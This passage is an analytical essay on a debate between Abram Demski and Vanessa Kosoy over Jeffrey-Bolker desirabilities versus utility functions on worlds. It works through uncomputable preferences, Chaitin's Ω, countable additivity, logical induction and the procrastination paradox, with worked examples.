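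Kosoy asked why anyone would want to reconcile the two. She thought Demski was confusing the preferences an ideal agent can have with those humans have. Humans are only partly coherent, and she saw no reason why a natural mathematical theory should determine how economists and hippies ought to settle their differences. She would rather treat human preferences as changing over time and have an AI learn how they change.

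Demski and Kosoy disagree about whether someone who revises their concepts discovers what they valued all along or starts to value something else. Kosoy's answer makes the theory of ideal agents much simpler, and Demski gave no example of an ideal agent that needs a more complex theory. But it leaves a problem for an AI meant to serve a human. A good argument and effective propaganda can both change what a person wants, and predicting the change isn't enough to determine which new preferences the AI should respect. Demski can at least describe the change from a good argument as good philosophical work and the change from propaganda as bad, though he offers no test for telling them apart.

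However, his example gives little support to the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. They assume a single algebra that already contains every event, so the agent could apply the axioms only if economics and the hippie outlook already shared a language. If anything, the example supports the open-ended process that Demski hoped to build on logical induction.

### Objections from other readers

The reader who preferred von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory said they noticed themselves weighing outcomes by likelihood, and felt that Jeffrey's framework required them to "pretend none of that ever happened". But a second reader said that when choosing between a videogame with a friend, some work and piano practice, they only tried to picture each event accurately, and didn't notice themselves then scoring the picture. The first reader replied that the second was describing changes in how likely various outcomes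 were.

Demski's reply also discussed Savage's theory, in which an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so evaluating outcomes one by one means imagining very detailed scenarios. Savage's remedy was to apply the theory to "small worlds", such as the decision whether to break an egg into an omelette. But an agent also needs a way to enlarge a small world that leaves out something important, and to keep its judgements in different small worlds consistent. Demski thinks this leads to something very similar to Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent can split an event into parts, estimate the probability and value of each, and combine the estimates. The first reader had described a similar procedure.

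The reader objected that one can think about a function of all outcomes without imagining each of them, just as one can understand the normal distribution without imagining every real number. This is a good answer to the claim that Savage's outcomes are too demanding. The introspective reports do little to settle the dispute, because the same ranking of events can be split into probability and desirability in several ways. The two readers could have had identical preferences and still described them differently.

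Another objection was that the framework seems to build in evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, rather than the act that would bring about the best results, as causal decision theory does. Demski granted the worry but pointed out that James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, also admires Jeffrey's framework.

The dilemma against a twin shows how this is possible. Suppose the outcome is worth 3 to you if you are both nice, 1 if you are both nasty, 4 if only your twin is nice, and 0 if only you are. If your twin has a 90% chance of doing whatever you do, being nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and being nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. An evidential decision theorist chooses by desirability alone, and so is nice.

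A causal decision theorist reasons that your choice can't affect your twin's, and so uses the same probability that your twin is nice whichever act you're considering. If that probability is 50%, being nice scores 1.5 and being nasty scores 2.5. Both calculations start from the same four desirabilities, so you can accept Jeffrey's account of value and still reject evidential decision theory. Kosoy rejects both evidential and causal decision theory. Ogren describes Kosoy's physicalist agents as using functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own program, wherever that program runs.

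Several readers thought that Demski had created the problem by taking "worlds" too literally. One gave the example of a coin toss. The possible results in the model are just "heads" and "tails", so nobody has to imagine two complete universes to work out the chance of heads. This reader wanted to keep standard probability theory but stop interpreting its outcomes as universes. But they also said that utility, like probability, applies to events and not to individual outcomes, which is most of what Demski was arguing for.

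Another reader proposed a model of the button with only two outcomes, "pressed" and "not pressed". Demski answered that this model is too small to represent what the agent sees, since each day it can observe only whether it has pressed the button that day. The reader then suggested using the two outcomes for utility alone and a richer set of possibilities for beliefs. Demski thought this gave up the usual view, in which utility is a function on the same worlds that are assigned probabilities, and came closer to Jeffrey's view.

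Demski also doubted that the worlds people imagine are ever complete. People learned about atoms and quarks without discarding the rest of their picture of the world, and someone can always add another fact. He treated even the thought that there is nothing more to add as another proposition the agent can consider.

These readers are right that a utility function needn't be about quarks, as Kosoy had also said. A small model works well until something outside it turns out to matter. Suppose the agent assigns +10 to "pressed", then learns that the button sometimes wakes a neighbour. It must then split "pressed" into a noisy outcome and a quiet one, with different utilities. If it keeps the old +10 as the probability-weighted average of the two, it is treating that number as a desirability. It could instead discard the number and define a new utility function on the larger model, but it would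 then need some other reason for its new preferences to agree with its old ones.

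## The dispute over preferences that no program can compute

In her other objection, Kosoy doubted that a theory of rational agents needs utility functions that no program can compute, and that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework handles them as easily as the button example suggests. Demski did not reply in the thread under her review, but the two had argued about part of this in 2020, and he had given another reader an answer that might serve as a defence.

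### Whether anyone has such preferences

Demski wanted to allow any preferences that nobody can exploit, in case humans have some of the odder ones. Kosoy is sceptical of generalizing for its own sake. She would rather understand the simplest nontrivial case before deciding which generalizations are worthwhile, and she thinks researchers are far from understanding agents with computable utility functions. Her argument supports studying computable preferences first, but it doesn't show that uncomputable ones are irrational.

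The reader who found the computability requirement absurd offered two examples of uncomputable preferences. In the first, a computer runs a program and pays its owner if the program ever halts. The owner wants the program to halt, although no general method can determine which programs do. Another reader replied that the money is no use to an owner who dies first. The second example avoids this objection, because a person can prefer universes where nothing ever destroys all life, whether or not they would live to see it.

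That wish is much more ordinary than wanting to press a button. But it is uncomputable only if extinction is equally bad no matter when it happens. Someone who gives each century of life half the weight of the previous one has a computable utility function, because extinction in a billion years is then almost as good as no extinction.

The same reader granted that an agent would find computable preferences easier to optimize, but denied that this shows what the agent wants. The reader thought a brain may only approximate its owner's preferences. Someone who disagreed answered that real agents are computable and that their judgements determine their utility functions. Readers who already rejected the requirement that utility functions be computable had little to learn from Demski's attack on it. Kosoy is a better opponent for Demski, because she defends computable utility functions as the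 right place to start without claiming that the alternative is impossible.

Demski also considered whether a better way of describing worlds would remove the problem, such as adding an initial digit that records whether the agent ever presses the button. A program could then read the utility from that digit, but a 1 followed by endless zeros would describe no world, because the 1 means that the agent presses the button and the zeros mean that it never does. He challenged a reader to find a way of describing worlds that makes the utility computable, covers every world and ensures that every string describes one.

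One can meet this challenge by letting the leftover string stand for a press on day 1 and using the position of the second 1 to encode presses on later days. This makes the utility computable, but then no program can always tell whether the agent presses on day 1, since it might have to read endless zeros. No program can read both the utility and the observations from the description, because it could then also calculate the utility from the observations, which is impossible in this example.

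### Missing optimal policies

Kosoy also pointed out that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy. With the original button, pressing on any day is worth 10, so pressing on any day is a best policy. Suppose instead that pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, and never pressing is still worth −10. Pressing on any day is then worse than pressing a day later, and never pressing is worst of all. If the utility function were continuous, never pressing would have to be worth 10, the limit of these values, and would be the best policy.

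Demski suggested aiming for bounded loss, a guarantee that the agent gets within some fixed amount of what it could have achieved. In this example, pressing on day 100 is worth 9.99, which is within 0.01 of anything the agent could get. So the lack of a best policy does little harm when utility has an upper limit. If pressing on day n were worth n, however, the agent could always have gained arbitrarily more by waiting. Demski admitted that such bounds are harder to obtain for utility than for beliefs.

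He also argued that optimality has to be partly subjective, because there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever. If an AI should be serving the preferences of the people watching it, and they want it to press the button now, it is making a mistake by waiting. This gives the designers a standard for judging the AI, but they still have to decide when it has waited too long.

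### A button controlled by a random program

Demski's example was easy to calculate because his probabilities for the different days added up to exactly 1/2. Kosoy's review gives a case where no program can compute the total. Someone draws a random program by flipping a fair coin for each digit of its code. A machine then runs the program and presses the button on round n if the program halts after n steps.

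The chance of a press in the first n rounds, h_n, is computable for every n. A program can read at most n digits of its code in n steps, so one can run each of the 2^n strings of n digits for n steps and count how many halt. For example, if 3 of the 8 three-digit strings halt within three steps, h_3 is 3/8. As n grows, h_n rises towards the chance that the program ever halts. This is Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, which no program can compute.

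To see why, suppose we knew that Ω was between 0.600 and 0.601. We could run all programs side by side until those that had halted accounted for a probability of at least 0.600. Any program of up to nine digits that was still running would never halt, because its probability of at least 1/512, or about 0.002, would push the total above 0.601. We would therefore know which programs of up to nine digits halt. With more digits of Ω, we could do the same for longer programs, so a program that computed Ω to any accuracy could be used to determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program.

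The agent's starting situation has desirability 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, which is also uncomputable. After the agent has watched n rounds without a press, the chance of a later press is (Ω − h_n)/(1 − h_n). This still can't be computed, because anyone who could compute it could work out Ω.

If the agent is offered a sure value of 2 in place of the machine, it should accept when Ω is below 0.6 and refuse when Ω is above 0.6. A program might happen to answer this one offer correctly, but no program can answer every possible offer correctly, because the answers would determine Ω.

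Demski had claimed only that an agent's expectations can be easy to compute even when its utility function is not, and his own example still shows this. Kosoy asks how often this happens. Her example isn't especially contrived, because drawing a random program in this way is standard in algorithmic information theory, and a computer can simulate the machine efficiently.

Computable utility functions have a clear advantage here. If a program can find the utility of every world to within 0.1 by reading the first million digits, an agent can compute its expected utility to within 0.1 by averaging over the possible first million digits. This works for any probabilities that are computable at every finite stage. In the button example, the method works for only some of these probabilities.

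### Giving up countable additivity

In 2020, a reader told Demski that the difficulty lay in the agent's probabilities, which Jeffrey's framework also uses. Demski replied that the usual approach requires countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that the button is ever pressed must equal the sum, over infinitely many rounds, of the probability that it is first pressed on each round. An agent can't enforce this rule by adjusting finitely many beliefs, and Demski said the Jeffrey-Bolker framework doesn't impose it.

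Neither he nor Kosoy applied this answer to the random program, so the analysis below is independent, and neither of them has endorsed it.

Without countable additivity, the agent's probability p that the machine ever presses the button only has to be at least as high as every h_n, so it can be any number from Ω upwards. If the agent picks a computable p, which must be strictly above Ω, then its probability of a later press after n quiet rounds is (p − h_n)/(1 − h_n), which a program can compute. The table gives the resulting desirabilities as if Ω were 0.6, to keep the numbers round.

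| h_n | Desirability if p = Ω | Desirability if p = 0.7 | Desirability if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −6 | −2 | 10 |
| 0.59 | −9.5 | −4.6 | 10 |
| Limit (0.6) | −10 | −5 | 10 |

The agent with p = 0.7 becomes more pessimistic as the rounds pass, but its desirability never falls below −5. The agent with p = 1 stays certain that the machine will press the button. Either agent could lower p whenever it proved that some program never halts. But such proofs can't bring p all the way down to Ω, because a program could then compute Ω from the falling upper bounds and the rising h_n.

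The defence also fails under Bolker's axioms. Peter Fishburn, in a 1981 review of theories of subjective expected utility, notes that both the probability and the measure ν in Bolker's theorem are countably additive. The agent with p = 0.7 violates the continuity axiom. As n grows, "no press in the first n rounds" narrows towards "no press ever", so its desirability should approach −10, but it approaches −5.

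Fishburn states the axiom only for events that have something ranked below them, and "no press ever" is at the bottom of the ranking. Adding "or a press on round 1" to every event in the sequence resolves this technicality. If round 1 has a probability of 0.03, the desirabilities of the events in the sequence approach about −4, while the event the sequence converges to has a desirability of about −8.2.

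An agent with p = 1 gives "no press ever" a probability of zero, and as Broome explains, the averaging axiom excludes such events from the ranking. If the agent cares only about the button, all the remaining events are tied, so continuity holds. But suppose it also values a coin landing heads at +1 and tails at −1. As n grows, the event "heads, or a press in the first n rounds" widens, and in the limit it is certain to happen. Its desirability approaches 10.25, but the desirability of the certain event is 10, so the agent again violates continuity.

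One can keep Bolker's axioms by treating "the machine ever presses the button" as a wider event than "it presses on round 1, or round 2, or round 3, and so on". The agent would then give the remaining probability, p − Ω, to a press that happens on no numbered round. This is strange, but an algebra without worlds permits it. However, the algebra still contains the event of a press on some numbered round, which has probability Ω, so the agent still can't compute every quantity in the framework.

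Demski therefore needs a weaker theory than Bolker's. Jeffrey revised the axioms in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), and according to Fishburn the new version allows events of probability zero. That would let the agent with p = 1 keep "no press ever" in its algebra, but it wouldn't by itself justify giving a press more probability than all the rounds together.

Giving up countable additivity is a respectable position. Yang Liu, in *Countable additivity idealization and conceptual realism*, quotes Savage's view that one should assume it only "as a special hypothesis in certain contexts". Countable additivity rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, which some philosophers consider coherent. But Howson (2024) reports that Lester Dubins found a strongly paradoxical consequence of rejecting it. Howson argues for a much weaker rule that blocks the paradox, and leaves open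 whether to accept countable additivity as well.

None of this favours events over worlds. Savage's theory has a utility function and doesn't require countable additivity, whereas Bolker's requires countable additivity and has no utility function. The weaker rule for probabilities also allows someone who defines utility on worlds to set p = 0.7 and calculate an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

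### Logical induction

In the market behind logical induction, a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the agent's probability for that statement. A share in utility pays as many dollars as the utility turns out to be. The traders start with different amounts of money, and these amounts act as a prior. Traders profit by correcting inconsistent prices, and they lose money and influence if they are consistently wrong.

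With the random program, such an agent wouldn't need to know Ω. It could use today's price for a press and revise it as the traders learn more about which programs halt. This meets Demski's aim of an agent that computes its expectations as it goes, though those expectations wouldn't be exactly coherent on any given day.

One reader suggested judging utility functions by a similar standard. A program can guess −10 for a world until it finds a button press, then switch to +10. It reaches the right answer after at most one correction, but if it never finds a press, it can't confirm that −10 is final. This standard would allow the button utility function and still exclude preferences that no sequence of guesses can settle. Another reader wasn't convinced that utility functions like the button one are legitimate.

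Logical induction's guarantee against unlimited exploitation doesn't ensure that every price ends up correct. The price of a share in a program's halting will eventually be right if the program halts, but it may settle at the wrong value if the program never does. Demski acknowledges in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the same is true of statements about whether someone will stop procrastinating.

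This does no harm in the simple button example, because an agent with any doubt that it will press later does best to press now. It can do harm when waiting has a real benefit. Suppose that pressing today is worth 10, that the value of a press grows by 10% a day, and that the market gives a 96% chance that the agent will press on some later day. Waiting is then worth at least 0.96 × 11 − 0.04 × 10 = 10.16, so the agent waits. If the market still gives 96% tomorrow, pressing will be worth 11 and waiting at least 11.2, so the agent will wait again, and it can keep waiting in this way forever.

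The traders would soon stop believing that the agent will press tomorrow, because each day would settle the previous day's bet. A prediction that it will press on some later day has no deadline, so a trader who bets against it never collects, even if the agent never presses. The agent's belief that it will eventually press is coherent but false. Demski compares it to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number but don't contradict the usual axioms of arithmetic.

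Kosoy wrote in her review that she remained unconvinced that logical induction could solve the procrastination paradox or handle uncomputable utility functions in general. Demski's account of endless procrastination supports her on the paradox. He could reply that no method can always recognize endless procrastination. But that reply also makes it harder to see the benefit of allowing the preference, if an agent that has it may act forever on a false belief about its own future.

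### Which framework is more general

Demski relied on Domotor's generalization of Bolker's axioms to convert utility functions into desirabilities when some events can't be split. Fishburn says Domotor's theory is for finite sets of states. If so, it would cover a single coin toss but not the button example, which has infinitely many days. One can instead fit the button example to Bolker's axioms by adding an endless series of irrelevant coin tosses to each world, so that every event can be split by how the next coin lands.

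The conversion in the other direction has to recover worlds from events. An ultrafilter does this by choosing one of every pair "E" and "not E" so that all the choices fit together, which amounts to a complete description of a world. This is probably why Demski had heard that the conversion requires ultrafilters. When the events are already sets of states, Fishburn gives a simpler route. Under suitable conditions, a result called the Radon-Nikodym theorem supplies a utility function u on the states, such that the desirability of any event A is

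U(A) = (1/P(A)) ∫_A u dP.

The integral is the probability-weighted total of u over the states in A. Roughly, the utility of a state is the number that desirabilities approach as the state is described in more and more detail. In Demski's original example, the desirability approaches −10, the utility of never pressing, as days pass without a press. But changing u on a set of states with total probability zero doesn't affect any desirability. So if every individual world has probability zero, the theorem doesn't determine how good any particular world is.

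So the two frameworks are closer than Demski's title suggests, at least when probabilities are countably additive. They still differ on computation. Demski claims that computable desirabilities need not come from a computable utility function, and his original example supports this. Its desirabilities are easy to compute, but its utility function is uncomputable. Changing the utility of never pressing the button can't fix this, because never pressing has a probability of 1/2.

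However, it supports the claim only for events the agent can describe. Bolker's algebra must contain the "or" of any collection of events, including "the agent first presses on a day in S" for every set S of days. With Demski's probabilities, the binary digits of this event's probability encode which days belong to S, so for most sets no program can compute it. An agent therefore can't compute the probability of every event in Bolker's algebra, even in the example Demski chose for its simplicity. To say that Jeffrey's framework covers more of the minds a computer could run, Demski would need axioms for a smaller collection of events, and he didn't supply any in this exchange.

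In a later paper, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein defend Jeffrey's framework as a better fit for embedded agents than Savage's, without discussing computability. Demski takes no side between the two frameworks in a later essay, *Coherent Care*, which is about how to judge decision theories and which he describes as "not very opinionated about this choice".
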